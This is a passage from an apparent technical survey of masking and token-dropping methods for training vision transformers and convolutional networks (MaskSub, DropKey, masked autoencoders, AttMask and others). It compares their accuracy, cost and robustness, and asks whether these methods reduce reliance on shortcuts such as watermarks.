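Masking half of the patches lowers accuracy much more when a transformer trains from scratch. In *Masking meets Supervision*, Heo, Kim and colleagues (2023) trained the Base model (ViT-B) on ImageNet for 100 epochs. It reached 77.4% accuracy when trained on intact images and 73.8% when every training image was missing half of its patches.

Overfitting doesn't explain this, because masking also raised the loss on intact training images. The network was learning the training set more slowly, as one would expect if it was trained to answer confidently from half of the evidence before it had learned to recognise the object.

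Heo and colleagues propose MaskSub, a form of joint training with a different target for the masked copy. Let p_c(x) be the network's probability for class c on the intact image x, and let x̃ be the same image with half of its patches missing. The loss for the intact copy is the usual cross-entropy with the true class y:

L_full = −log p_y(x).

For the masked copy, the target is the network's own prediction on the intact image:

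L_part = −Σ_c p_c(x) log p_c(x̃).

Training minimises the average of the two. In pseudo-code, one pass over the data is:

```
for images, labels in training_batches:
    full   = softmax(network(images))
    part   = softmax(network(drop_half_of_patches(images)))
    target = constant(full)        # no gradient through the target
    loss   = (cross_entropy(full, labels)
              + cross_entropy(part, target)) / 2
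    update_weights(loss)
```

If the target were not treated as a constant, training could lower the second loss by making the network's prediction on the intact image worse.

The derivative of L_part with respect to the network's score for class c on the masked copy is p_c(x̃) − p_c(x). At the start of training, both predictions are close to uniform, so this difference is nearly zero and the masked copy has little effect. If the target were the true label instead, the derivative for the correct class would be close to −1 from the first step. Once the network predicts the intact image confidently and correctly, the soft target p(x) is almost the same as the label. Heo and colleagues found that the gradient from the masked copy was small at first and grew during training.

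| Patches dropped | Masked images only: accuracy | Masked images only: loss on intact images | MaskSub: accuracy | MaskSub: loss on intact images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 76.3 | 6.60 | 79.0 | 5.89 |
| 50% | 73.8 | 7.02 | 79.4 | 5.81 |
| 75% | 67.3 | 8.08 | 79.2 | 5.84 |

*ImageNet accuracy in per cent and training loss (in thousandths) for ViT-B after 100 epochs, from Heo and colleagues. Standard training gives 77.4 and 6.42.*

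With MaskSub, accuracy hardly depends on how many patches are missing. The loss on intact training images is also lower than in standard training, so MaskSub avoids the damage from masking and also speeds up learning in this setting.

The gains are smaller with longer training. Heo and colleagues added MaskSub to DeiT-III, a strong training recipe for vision transformers, and left its other settings unchanged.

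| Network | 400 epochs | 800 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 80.4 → 81.1 | 81.4 → 81.7 |
| ViT-B | 83.5 → 84.1 | 83.8 → 84.2 |
| ViT-L | 84.5 → 85.2 | 84.9 → 85.3 |
| ViT-H | 85.1 → 85.7 | 85.2 → 85.7 |

*ImageNet accuracy in per cent without and with MaskSub, from Heo and colleagues. The networks run from small (S) to huge (H).*

Because the masked copy has half as many tokens, MaskSub takes about 1.5 times as much computation as standard training. For ViT-B, 400 epochs took 25.1 GPU days instead of 17.3. Standard training for 600 epochs, which takes about as long, gave 83.7% accuracy, compared with 84.1% for 400 epochs of MaskSub. For ViT-S, MaskSub's advantage with equal computation was 0.5 percentage points after the shorter training but only 0.1 after the longer one.

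Most of the benefit depends on the soft target. Without it, the gain at 400 epochs fell to 0.1 points for both ViT-S and ViT-B. In that version, the target for the masked copy was presumably the true label, which is close to the joint training that Fong and Vedaldi used. The result supports the suspicion that masking alone adds little clean accuracy to a modern training recipe.

The soft target also works without hiding any part of the image. Heo and colleagues replaced the masking of the second copy with ordinary dropout inside the network. After 100 epochs, this reached 79.1%, close to the 79.4% with masking. With 400 epochs of training, dropout improved ViT-B by 0.3 points, compared with 0.6 for masking. So a good part of the improvement comes from training a weakened version of the network to match the full one, however it is weakened.

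MaskSub can also be used with convolutional networks. Heo and colleagues filled the masked squares with zeros, which saves no computation, so training takes twice as much computation as usual. Accuracy rose from 79.7% to 80.0% for ResNet-50 and from 81.8% to 82.8% for the much deeper ResNet-152, in line with Fong and Vedaldi's view that larger networks benefit more from occlusion. However, ResNet-50 reached 80.4% with standard training for twice as long.

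Fine-tuning with MaskSub gave mixed results. It raised ViT-S's accuracy on a dataset of car models from 81.2% to 92.2%, but lowered ViT-B's accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 91.9% to 89.6%.

### Dropping attention instead of patches

*DropKey* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2022) keeps every token in the network but hides some of them from individual attention computations. For each token i, it sets a random selection of the scores q(i)·k(j)/√d to minus infinity before the softmax turns them into attention weights. The corresponding weights become zero, and the others grow so that they still sum to one.

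Ordinary dropout acts on the attention weights after the softmax. Suppose a token's attention weights on three patches are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and dropout with a rate of 0.3 removes the first. Dropout then divides the other two by 0.7, giving 0.43 and 0.14, which sum to 0.57. DropKey removes the patch before the softmax, so the other two weights become 0.75 and 0.25, which sum to 1.

Lin, Huang and colleagues (*DropAttention*, 2019) had already used a version for text that drops attention weights after the softmax and rescales the rest to sum to one, which gives the same result. Their motive was similar to that of Hide-and-Seek, since review classifiers often rely on only a few emotional words. On movie reviews, accuracy rose from 76.92% to 78.80%. They tested the method only on language tasks.

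Averaged over many masks, DropKey lowers large weights and raises small ones. If two patches have weights of 0.9 and 0.1 and each is dropped half of the time, there are three equally likely cases in which at least one remains. The weights in these cases are (0.9, 0.1), (1, 0) and (0, 1), which average about (0.63, 0.37). Li and colleagues argue that this counteracts attention's tendency to reinforce itself. In a simplified model, they find that a patch with a large weight also gets larger updates, which increase its weight further, until a few patches dominate the output. This resembles gradient starvation, with patches in place of cues.

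Because this smoothing is absent at test time, training ends with 50 epochs of fine-tuning without DropKey. On ImageNet, DropKey raised the accuracy of four transformers by 0.14 to 0.38 percentage points. The largest gain was in T2T-19, a transformer that builds its tokens in several steps, which rose from 82.56% to 82.94%.

Dropping keys works best when the share dropped falls from the first layer to the last. On CIFAR-100, T2T-19 reached 80.1% accuracy with a falling share, 78.4% with a constant one and 78.0% with a rising one. Dropping keys independently worked better than dropping square blocks of neighbouring keys. The smaller T2T-14 reached 79.2% with independent dropping, 78.7% with 3 by 3 blocks and 77.5% with 5 by 5 blocks.

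Li and colleagues conclude that transformers don't need structured dropping. This holds for clean accuracy, but it may not hold for a shortcut that covers several patches, because independent dropping rarely hides all of those patches.

DropKey is also a poor way to hide even a single patch. Each token has its own mask, so if the class token can't attend to a patch in one layer, other tokens can still attend to it and pass the information on. The class token can also attend to the patch in the next layer. With 12 layers and a drop rate of 0.3 in each, the chance that the patch is masked from the class token in every layer is below one in a million.

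Models trained with DropKey are more accurate when patches are missing, but mostly because they are already more accurate on complete images. With half of the patches removed at random, T2T-19 fell from 78.4% to 73.1% after standard training and from 80.1% to 75.8% after DropKey. For the deeper T2T-24, the two drops in accuracy were almost the same, at 5.1 and 5.0 points. Li and colleagues also show that DropKey spreads the class token's attention over more patches, but this doesn't by itself mean that the prediction depends on more of them.

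*AttentionDrop* targets the largest attention scores instead of random ones. Baig, Gillani and colleagues (2025), in *AttentionDrop*, describe three variants:

- **Hard masking** takes the highest few scores of each token and sets each of them to zero with a small probability.
- **Blurring** averages each score with those of neighbouring tokens.
- **Consistency training** applies one of these twice to the same input and penalises differences between the two outputs.

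Hard masking is the closest of these to salient masking, but the masked tokens still receive attention. It sets a token's score to zero before the softmax, which leaves the token with a factor of exp(0) = 1. If the score was negative, the token's weight goes up. DropKey avoids this by setting the score to minus infinity.

On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 93.5% with ordinary dropout, 94.5% with hard masking and 94.8% with consistency training added. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 74.2%, 75.3% and 75.6%. Under an adversarial attack, which changes each pixel slightly to cause an error, Baig and colleagues report 48.2% accuracy for the best variant and 43.1% for dropout. The dropout figure is surprisingly high, since networks trained without adversarial examples usually score close to zero under attacks of this strength.

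The abstract lists ImageNet among the experiments, but the paper reports only speed and memory use for it. The theoretical bound relies on the divergence between a normal distribution and a single point. That divergence is infinite, so the bound doesn't guarantee anything.

### MaskAnyNet and the return of the hidden patches

Hong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *MaskAnyNet*, treat the hidden regions as useful information that masking wastes. Their network works on two inputs:

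1. Mask part of the image, about a quarter in the best setting.
2. Cut out the original content of the masked blocks and stitch it together in the same relative order to form a second image.
3. Enlarge this second image to the size of the first, and pass both through the early layers of the network.
4. Combine the two sets of features, align them with a few convolutional layers, and pass the result through the remaining layers.

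ViT-B reached 79.51% accuracy on ImageNet without masking, 79.88% with masking alone, and 81.07% with the complete method. For ResNet-34, the corresponding figures were 71.67%, 72.12%, and 73.12%. Most of the gain therefore comes from returning the hidden content. The size of the gain for ViT-B is uncertain because a later comparison in the same paper lists the complete method at 79.51%, the same as the baseline, without explanation. The paper also doesn't say whether masking continues at test time.

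This design seems counterproductive for a network that relies on a local shortcut. When the mask covers a watermark, the watermark reappears in the second image, enlarged and with less of the photograph around it. Training then does no more than standard training to make the network learn from the rest of the image. Hong and colleagues show saliency maps that cover more of the object and less of the background, but these are selected examples and share the general weaknesses of saliency maps.

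### Pruning tokens for speed

Other methods remove tokens to make a trained transformer faster. They remove the least important tokens, whereas salient masking removes the most important ones. As Liu and colleagues describe it, DynamicViT adds a small module that estimates the importance of each patch and discards the least important ones at test time. EViT gradually reduces the number of tokens by keeping those that receive the most attention and merging the others. This makes the model 50% faster and lowers its ImageNet accuracy by 0.3 points.

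Pruning of this kind could make reliance on a small region worse. If a network recognises cartons by their watermark, pruning probably ranks the watermark's tokens as important and keeps them, but it may drop the tokens that show the box. Training with such pruning would then make the network even less likely to learn the shape of the box. EViT's merged tokens keep some of the information from the less important tokens, which may reduce this effect. Pruning could also help, for instance if the network attends mainly to the object and the dropped tokens show a misleading background.

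EViT's small loss of accuracy doesn't settle the question, because a shortcut usually works on ordinary test images too.

### Tests for reliance on shortcuts

None of these papers on token and attention dropping planted a shortcut, reversed one or measured worst-group accuracy. PatchDropout and DropKey were tested for accuracy and for robustness to missing patches. *AttentionDrop* reports accuracy, adversarial robustness and calibration (how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy), and *MaskAnyNet* reports accuracy on classification, object detection and segmentation.

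The MaskSub experiments come closest to a test for shortcuts. Heo and colleagues evaluated their 800-epoch models on several altered or unusual test sets, including ImageNet-A, which contains natural photographs that mislead many classifiers, and ObjectNet, which shows objects with unusual backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints. Three other sets vary an object's size, location and rotation, and they describe these as tests for spurious correlations with the background.

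| Test set | ViT-S | ViT-B | ViT-L | ViT-H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, clean | 81.4 → 81.7 | 83.8 → 84.2 | 84.9 → 85.3 | 85.2 → 85.7 |
| ImageNet-A | 23.4 → 26.9 | 36.8 → 41.9 | 45.3 → 51.1 | 51.9 → 58.3 |
| ObjectNet | 32.6 → 33.5 | 35.7 → 37.2 | 38.8 → 40.0 | 40.1 → 41.7 |
| Size varied | 55.0 → 56.7 | 58.0 → 59.0 | 59.8 → 60.2 | 61.9 → 62.4 |
| Location varied | 39.8 → 42.5 | 42.7 → 44.8 | 46.5 → 46.8 | 49.0 → 50.1 |
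| Rotation varied | 37.8 → 39.9 | 41.5 → 43.3 | 45.0 → 45.9 | 46.8 → 48.4 |

*Accuracy in per cent without and with MaskSub, from Heo and colleagues.*

MaskSub helped in every case, and its gain of 3.5 to 6.4 points on ImageNet-A is large compared with the gain in clean accuracy. Error on corrupted images (ImageNet-C) also fell by 1.2 to 1.6 points. But training with MaskSub took 1.5 times as much computation, and better models tend to do better on all of these sets. Without MaskSub, moving from ViT-B to ViT-L adds 3.8 points when the location varies, which is more than MaskSub adds to any of the networks. So these results are only weak evidence that MaskSub makes a network less dependent on shortcuts.

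The soft target may preserve a shortcut in some images. If a misleading cue makes the network misclassify an intact training image, the network is trained to give the same wrong answer for the masked copy, even when the mask hides the cue. Using the true label as the target would train it to give the correct answer.

The toy example with two cues extends to MaskSub. Suppose the mask drops each cue independently half of the time, and the masked copy's output has to match the intact output a·s + b·c. Setting the gradients of the squared errors to zero gives a + 0.6b = 1 and 0.6a + b = 0.8, so the shortcut's weight a is about 0.81 and the wider cue's weight b is about 0.31. The model is right 90% of the time when the shortcut is missing, but always wrong when it is reversed. If the mask always hid only the shortcut, the weights would be 0.36 and 0.8, and the model would be right 90% of the time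 even with a reversed shortcut.

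## Masked-image pre-training compared with masking under labels

Nearly all the methods described so far train a network to predict a class from a partly hidden image. Masked-image pre-training instead teaches the network to predict the hidden parts, without using labels. Fine-tuning with labels comes afterwards, usually on intact images.

### The masked autoencoder

He, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, describe the best-known version, the masked autoencoder (MAE). For a 224-pixel image with 196 patches, one training step works as follows:

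1. Turn each patch into a token and add its position embedding.
2. Delete a random 75% of the tokens, which leaves 49.
3. Run these 49 tokens through the encoder, an ordinary vision transformer.
4. Fill each of the 147 gaps with a copy of the mask token, a single trained vector, and add position embeddings to the whole list again.
5. Run all 196 tokens through the decoder, a smaller transformer that predicts the 768 colour values of each patch.
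6. Compute the average squared error over the hidden patches only, and update both networks.

After pre-training, the decoder is no longer needed. The encoder gets a new classification layer and trains on whole images with labels.

The encoder processes only real patches and never receives a mask token. When He and colleagues put mask tokens into the encoder of ViT-L, its accuracy after fine-tuning fell from 84.9% to 84.2%. In linear probing, which freezes the encoder and trains only a linear classifier on its features, accuracy fell from 73.5% to 59.6%. They attribute both drops to a mismatch between pre-training, where most of the input would be mask tokens, and later use, where there are none. Occlusion methods that fill regions with grey create the same kind of mismatch.

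The short input also reduces the compute needed for each pre-training step. The encoder processes a quarter of the tokens, and the decoder processes all of them with 9% of the encoder's compute per token, so a step takes about a third of the compute of a pass over the whole image. But pre-training lasts 800 epochs, which by this estimate take as much compute as about 270 epochs on whole images, and fine-tuning adds another 50. He and colleagues trained a ViT-L from scratch with labels for 200 epochs.

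With 1,600 epochs of pre-training, accuracy on ImageNet was 83.6% for ViT-B, 85.9% for ViT-L and 86.9% for ViT-H. Training from scratch gave 82.3%, 82.6% and 83.1%. More supervised training probably wouldn't close the gap for the two larger networks, which were already starting to overfit. (MaskSub, which uses labels throughout, did better than MAE on ViT-B, at 84.2%, but worse on ViT-H, at 85.7%.)

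### What reconstruction rewards

A label loss rewards any visible cue that predicts the class. Once the watermark has settled that an image shows a carton, the gradient for every other cue is small. Reconstruction is much harder to satisfy with one cue, because the network has to predict 147 × 768 = 112,896 colour values per image. The prediction with the lowest squared error for a hidden patch xⱼ is its average over all images that share the visible patches:

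x̂ⱼ = E[xⱼ | visible patches].

The encoder can therefore lower the loss by using any visible content that helps predict xⱼ. The watermark gives little information about where the box's edges are, so the encoder must also represent the box.

But reconstruction doesn't discourage the encoder from representing the watermark, because a network that recognises the characters from a few visible strokes can predict the rest of them more accurately. Pre-training should help the encoder learn other cues despite this shortcut, but its features will still include the watermark.

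The mask determines how far apart the related regions are. If a hidden patch has a visible neighbour, the network can often fill it in by continuing the neighbour's colours and lines. When half of the patches are hidden at random, the chance that all four neighbours of a hidden patch away from the image's edge are also hidden is 6%. When 75% are hidden, the chance is 31%. A high mask ratio therefore makes simple continuation less useful, although most hidden patches still have a visible neighbour.

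He and colleagues compared several kinds of mask on ViT-L:

| Mask | Patches hidden | Fine-tuning | Linear probing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random patches | 75% | 84.9 | 73.5 |
| Regular grid, one patch in four visible | 75% | 84.0 | 66.0 |
| Large blocks | 50% | 83.9 | 72.3 |
| Large blocks | 75% | 82.8 | 63.9 |

*ImageNet accuracy in per cent, from He and colleagues. Training from scratch gives 82.5.*

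The grid leaves a visible patch next to every hidden one. It gave sharper reconstructions than random masks but worse features, which supports the idea that the network learns less when it can fill in a hidden patch by simply continuing its neighbours. Large blocks force the network to use more distant patches, yet they gave the worst result at 75% masking. Using distant patches therefore helps only while the visible patches still allow a reasonable guess. The poor result with large blocks is also a problem for removing shortcuts, because large blocks hide a whole watermark more often than random patches, which rarely do.

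Li, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Architecture-Agnostic Masked Image Modeling*, measured how patches work together in fine-tuned networks. For two patches i and j and a set S of m other visible patches, they compute

f(S with i and j) − f(S with i) − f(S with j) + f(S),

where f is the log-odds of the correct class. The result is zero if the two patches contribute independently. A ViT-S trained from scratch showed mostly interactions in which S held less than 5% of the patches. With masked pre-training, interactions were stronger when S held between 5% and 50%. The network thus combines evidence from more of the image, and this effect lasts through fine-tuning. However, m counts the patches in the context and doesn't measure their distance from one another.

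### The occlusion-invariance account

Kong and Zhang (2022), in *Understanding Masked Image Modeling via Learning Occlusion Invariant Feature*, offer a more specific explanation. They argue that masked pre-training works because the encoder learns features that stay the same when parts of the image are missing. Write x_v for the visible part of an image, x_h for the hidden part, f for the encoder and d for the decoder. MAE minimises

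‖d(f(x_v)) − x_h‖²

over the hidden positions. Now suppose the encoder preserves enough detail that a second decoder d′ could recover the hidden part from its own features, so that x_h ≈ d′(f(x_h)). Substituting this gives

‖d(f(x_v)) − d′(f(x_h))‖².

Both terms now depend on the encoder's features, one on features of the visible part and the other on features of the hidden part. This has the form of contrastive learning, which trains a network to give similar features to two altered versions of an image. The alterations are usually cropping and colour changes, but in MAE they would be two complementary masks.

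The algebra supports a weaker conclusion than invariance. The loss is zero whenever the two decoded images agree on the hidden patches, even if the features differ, because the decoders can differ too. The assumption also requires f(x_h) to contain the details of the hidden patches, but f(x_v) can contain those details only as far as the visible part predicts them.

Kong and Zhang therefore tested the account on ViT-B. R-MAE minimises the rewritten loss plus a term that keeps the second decoder accurate. C-MAE drops the decoder and uses a standard contrastive loss, which pulls together features from the two parts of an image and pushes them away from features of other images.

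| Pre-training | Accuracy after 100 epochs of fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| None | 80.9 |
| MAE, all of ImageNet | 83.1 |
| R-MAE, all of ImageNet | 82.7 |
| C-MAE, all of ImageNet | 82.9 |
| MAE, 1,000 images | 82.2 |
| MAE, one image | 82.3 |
| Supervised, 1,000 images | 81.0 |
| MoCo v3 (contrastive), 1,000 images | 79.2 |

*ImageNet accuracy in per cent for ViT-B, from Kong and Zhang. Training from scratch for 300 epochs gives 82.1.*

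C-MAE came within 0.2 points of MAE, so predicting pixels doesn't seem to be essential. C-MAE's training failed without random colour changes, but adding them to MAE brought no gain.

They then compared each network's features for whole images with its features for the same images with 10% to 90% of the patches missing. Their measure, CKA, is close to 1 when two sets of features arrange the images in the same way. MAE, R-MAE and C-MAE scored high. Supervised training and MoCo v3 scored lower, especially when many patches were missing. Fine-tuning reduced the similarity, but it stayed higher than in a network trained from scratch.

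Pre-training MAE on a single image gave a gain of 1.4 points, compared with 2.2 points from pre-training on all of ImageNet. One image can't teach a network how animals relate to their surroundings. Kong and Zhang conclude that the encoder learns a general form of occlusion invariance that hardly depends on the data.

The paper's appendix makes this account doubtful. After fine-tuning, the similarity score of the one-image network fell well below 0.5 when 70% of the patches were missing, so the network had largely lost its invariance but kept its gain in accuracy. With ten images, stronger augmentation also raised accuracy a little without improving invariance. A simpler explanation is that even brief masked pre-training gives the weights a better starting point for optimisation. The network pre-trained on all of ImageNet did keep more of its invariance, so the account may still be right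 about tolerance of missing patches, even if it doesn't fully explain accuracy on clean images.

### Accuracy when patches are missing

Li and colleagues tested whether the final prediction stays correct when patches are removed, which feature similarity doesn't show. They used ImageNet-100, a subset with 100 classes, and trained ViT-S and ResNet-50 in three ways: from scratch with labels, with contrastive pre-training, and with masked pre-training. Both kinds of pre-training lasted 400 epochs, followed by 100 epochs of fine-tuning. They then removed a growing share of the 16-pixel patches from the test images and plotted the accuracy, with separate curves for removing patches at random and in order of saliency.

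Masked pre-training gave the most robust networks of the three, for both architectures and both ways of removing patches. Augmentations that remove or replace regions, such as Random Erasing and CutMix, also made supervised training more robust, but less so than masked pre-training. ViT-S lost less accuracy than ResNet-50 as patches were removed. On the full ImageNet dataset, Li and colleagues' method, A²MIM, was more robust than contrastive methods and the earlier masked method SimMIM.

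The curves for random dropping partly reflect the networks' exposure to images with random patches missing during masked pre-training. Salient dropping is a better test of reliance on small regions because it removes the evidence a network would be expected to use first. Even so, a network that can recognize an animal when its face is hidden may still rely on a watermark when one is present.

A²MIM shows that the choice of fill also matters in pre-training. It fills the hidden patches with the mean colour and adds the mask token to a later layer, which lets it work with convolutional networks. On ResNet-50, the mean colour alone raised ImageNet-100 accuracy from 87.75% to 88.19%. On ImageNet, ResNet-50 reached 79.8% when trained from scratch, 79.0% when pre-trained with an adapted MAE, and 80.4% with the full A²MIM.

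### Pre-training that chooses its masks

Random masks often leave the most informative parts of an object visible. AttMask hides these parts deliberately, much as salient masking does, but without labels. Kakogeorgiou, Gidaris and colleagues (2022), in *What to Hide from Your Students*, add it to iBOT, a method with two copies of a vision transformer. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's. A training step has four parts:

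1. Run the teacher on the whole image.
2. Take the attention that the class token places on each patch in the last layer, averaged over the layer's parallel attention computations.
3. Replace the patches with the most attention by a mask token. The share is drawn at random between 10% and 50%, and half of the images stay intact.
4. Train the student to match the teacher's features for the hidden patches, and its class token for another view of the image.

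Because iBOT runs the teacher on the whole image anyway, the attention map costs nothing extra.

| Patches hidden | Nearest neighbours | Linear probing | CIFAR-100, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random blocks, 10–50% | 46.7 | 56.4 | 86.0 |
| Random patches, 10–50% | 47.8 | 56.7 | 86.1 |
| Random patches, 75% | 47.3 | 55.5 | 85.5 |
| Least attended, 10–50% | 44.0 | 53.4 | 84.6 |
| Most attended, 10–50% | 49.7 | 57.9 | 86.6 |

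*Accuracy in per cent after pre-training on 20% of ImageNet, from Kakogeorgiou and colleagues. The first two columns of results are for ImageNet. Nearest neighbours classifies an image by the training images with the most similar features.*

AttMask beat masking random patches by 1.9 points with nearest neighbours and 1.2 with linear probing. Hiding the least attended patches was worse than hiding random ones, so the choice of region matters here. But AttMask's advantage nearly vanishes with more training. After 300 epochs on all of ImageNet and full fine-tuning, accuracy was 81.3% with AttMask and 81.1% with random blocks.

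Nearest-neighbour accuracy also fell, to 48.5%, when up to 70% of an image could be masked, possibly because the masks covered whole objects. In a separate comparison, accuracy was 44.2% when every image was masked and 49.4% when half were left intact. This is consistent with Fong and Vedaldi's view that a network needs to see both masked and intact images.

Kakogeorgiou and colleagues also blacked out the most salient parts of the test images, using attention maps from a different network to find them. AttMask's advantage over random blocks grew from 1.3 points on intact images to 2.4 with 30% of the patches hidden and 3.5 with 70%. They used linear probing, which tests the pre-trained features, so the advantage might shrink after fine-tuning, as the gain in clean accuracy did.

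On the Background Challenge, AttMask reportedly reduces dependence on the background, but the effect is small. Replacing a background from the same class with a random one lowered accuracy by 14.9 points after pre-training with random patch masking and by 13.9 points with AttMask. With the object masked out, AttMask's accuracy was higher (40.6% against 34.9%), so its features also seem to make better use of the rest of the image.

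ADIOS learns where to mask. Shi, Siddharth and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Masking for Self-Supervised Learning*, train two networks against each other. An occlusion network proposes several masks for each image. The encoder tries to give the masked and the original image similar features, while the occlusion network tries to make them differ. To stop it from simply hiding everything, they add a penalty of

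1 / sin(πs)

for a mask with an average value of s. The penalty is 1 at s = 0.5 and grows without limit as s approaches 0 or 1. At s = 0.05, roughly the area of a 3 by 3 block of patches, it is already 6.4. ADIOS therefore favours large regions, often whole objects, over something as small as a watermark.

Shi and colleagues added ADIOS to three label-free methods that normally use no masks. In linear probing on small images from 100 ImageNet classes, it raised ResNet-18's accuracy from 56.3% to 61.4% with one method (BYOL), but by less than a point with the other two (SimCLR and SimSiam). Training needs a separate pass for each mask. A version with one mask per image, which needs less compute, raised accuracy by 6.5 points with BYOL on larger images but lowered it by 1.4 points with SimCLR. Shi and colleagues also report that ADIOS's masks and masks of the true objects both clearly outperform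 the random masks used by other methods.

Other methods choose masks by difficulty. *Masked Modeling for Self-supervised Representation Learning on Vision and Beyond* (2024) describes HPM, in which a teacher predicts how hard each patch is to reconstruct and the masks go from easy to hard during training.

None of these criteria specifically identifies shortcuts. Unlike a saliency map for a class, attention learned without labels has no particular tendency to highlight a watermark, because pre-training doesn't connect the watermark with a class.

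### Reliance on shortcuts after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning uses whole, labeled images with the watermark visible, the same conditions in which models learn shortcuts. In the toy example, the model was given both cues as features, and standard training still put all the weight on the shortcut. A classifier may therefore not use the features for the box even if pre-training improves them.

*On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022) supports this distinction between having features and using them. It compares many architectures and kinds of pre-training, with 78 models each on Waterbirds and CelebA, and measures worst-group accuracy before and after DFR, which retrains only the last layer on data balanced across the subgroups. Features from standard training were good enough for DFR to improve on the best earlier results on both datasets. Models with higher accuracy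 on the training distribution generally also did better after DFR. The study doesn't isolate the effect of masking, but if masked pre-training improves the features, much of the benefit may appear only after the last layer is corrected.

Direct tests from 2025 and 2026 seem scarce. A convincing test would pre-train networks on the same images with and without masks, fine-tune them on data containing a shortcut, and then evaluate them with the shortcut removed or reversed. The nearest recent result is from *Pan-FM*, where random masking only moved the model's attention to another organ.

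Tests on altered versions of ImageNet give indirect evidence, and it depends heavily on the size of the network.

| Test set | ViT-B | ViT-L | ViT-H |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C, corrupted (error) | 45.8 → 51.7 | 42.3 → 41.8 | 41.3 → 33.8 |
| ImageNet-A, misleading photographs | 27.2 → 35.9 | 29.6 → 57.1 | 33.1 → 68.2 |
| ImageNet-R, paintings and other renditions | 49.4 → 48.3 | 50.9 → 59.9 | 50.3 → 64.4 |
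| ImageNet-Sketch, drawings | 35.6 → 34.5 | 37.5 → 45.3 | 38.0 → 49.6 |

*Results with supervised training from scratch and with MAE, from He and colleagues. Accuracy in per cent, except in the first row, where lower is better.*

With MAE, ViT-B did worse than its supervised baseline on three of the four sets, although its clean accuracy was higher. The larger networks improved on all four, and by much more than on clean images, except that ViT-L's error on corrupted images fell by only 0.5 points. The supervised baselines barely improved with size, so part of the larger networks' gain may come from MAE preventing overfitting.

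Measurements of shape bias (how far a network follows an object's shape rather than its texture) by Kong and Zhang are also mixed. Networks pre-trained with MAE relied on shape more than supervised networks did, but less than those trained with MoCo v3, and longer pre-training shifted all the masked methods toward texture. Kong and Zhang suggest that predicting pixels requires learning texture. Since texture can be recognised from a small patch, this counts somewhat against the idea that reconstruction makes a network rely on the whole object.

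One recent result on token dropping directly concerns shortcuts, though it comes from compressing a trained model. *When Masking Helps or Hurts Robustness in Compressed CLIP* (2026) compares how closely CLIP's object and background patches match the text for the class. On Waterbirds the background patches match better than the bird, while on CelebA the face matches better than its surroundings. The paper's central claim is that this ordering predicts whether its masking method raises or lowers worst-group accuracy, which would mean the same masking could help on one dataset and hurt on another.

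### The four approaches side by side

| | Random occlusion | Salient masking | Token dropping | Masked pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What is hidden** | Random regions, covered with a fill value | The regions with the highest saliency | Random patches, deleted from the input | Usually random patches, 75% in MAE; the most attended ones in AttMask |
| **What the network predicts** | The class | The class | The class; in MaskSub, also its own prediction for the intact image | The pixels or features of the hidden patches, then the class in fine-tuning |
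| **Labels needed** | For all training images | For all training images, but not for the shortcut | For all training images | Only for fine-tuning |
| **Cost** | Almost none; double with joint training | Saliency maps and extra training; 1.54 times standard training for SS-CA | About half with half of the patches; 1.5 times standard training for MaskSub | A long extra stage, at about a third of the usual cost per epoch for MAE |
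| **What has been tested** | Clean accuracy, localisation, covered images; planted shortcuts only as a baseline for MaskTune | Planted shortcuts, worst-group accuracy, changed backgrounds and styles | Clean accuracy, missing patches, altered ImageNet sets | Clean accuracy, random and salient dropping, altered ImageNet sets, changed backgrounds |

*Costs are for training and relative to standard training on whole images.*

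## Robustness to missing, corrupted and attacked patches

A missing patch removes evidence from an image. Noise or blur distorts the evidence, usually across the whole image, and a patch designed by an attacker adds evidence for a wrong class. A network can be robust to one of these and still fail under another, so each needs its own test.

### Missing patches

Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021), in *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers*, removed patches from ImageNet's validation images and measured the accuracy of networks that they had not retrained for this. Their procedure, PatchDrop, divides an image into a 14 by 14 grid and sets the pixels of some patches to zero. It has three versions:

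- **Random PatchDrop** removes patches at random positions. The results are averages of five runs.
- **Salient PatchDrop** removes the patches that hold the top Q% of the foreground information.
- **Non-salient PatchDrop** removes the patches that hold the lowest Q%.

The foreground information comes from the attention maps of DINO, a transformer trained without labels. Q is therefore a share of attention rather than of the image's area. Half of the foreground information may lie in only a tenth of the pixels, so the salient and non-salient tests can hide very different amounts of the image at the same Q.

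With half of the patches missing at random, DeiT-S, a small vision transformer, reached 70% accuracy. ResNet-50, which has about as many weights, reached 0.1%, the same as guessing among 1,000 classes. The larger DeiT-B still reached 37% with 90% of the patches missing. The transformers also did much better than ResNet-50 in the salient and non-salient tests. DeiT-B's accuracy was 81.7% on intact images, 75.5% with half of the patches removed at random, and 68.1% and 71.3% in the two attention-guided tests at Q = 50. (The paper's labels for the last two figures contradict each other, so it is unclear which belongs to which test.)

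These results don't isolate the effect of the architecture, because the DeiT models had heavy data augmentation in training and ResNet-50 did not.

The size of the missing pieces matters as well as their total area. Naseer and colleagues repeated the random test with coarser and finer grids. On a 4 by 4 grid, where each missing square is 56 pixels wide, the gap between transformers and ResNet-50 narrowed. They think this is because large squares at high mask ratios remove everything that identifies the object. The transformers did best when the missing squares lined up with their patches. Shifting the masks out of alignment left the ranking similar, but ViT-L lost a lot of accuracy. The models did worse when half of the pixels were removed individually than when half of the image was removed in patches.

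For a local shortcut, the coarse grid is the more informative test, because scattered 16-pixel patches rarely hide a whole watermark.

### What a blank region does to the prediction

ResNet-50's score of 0.1% is suspiciously low, because a network that only lacked some evidence should do better than chance with half of the image still visible. Another experiment by Naseer and colleagues suggests that the black area itself lowers accuracy. They shrank each image to 128 by 128 pixels and placed it in a corner of a black 224 by 224 square, which made the objects smaller but hid no part of the image. DeiT-S classified 62.9% of these images correctly and ResNet-50 only 5.4%.

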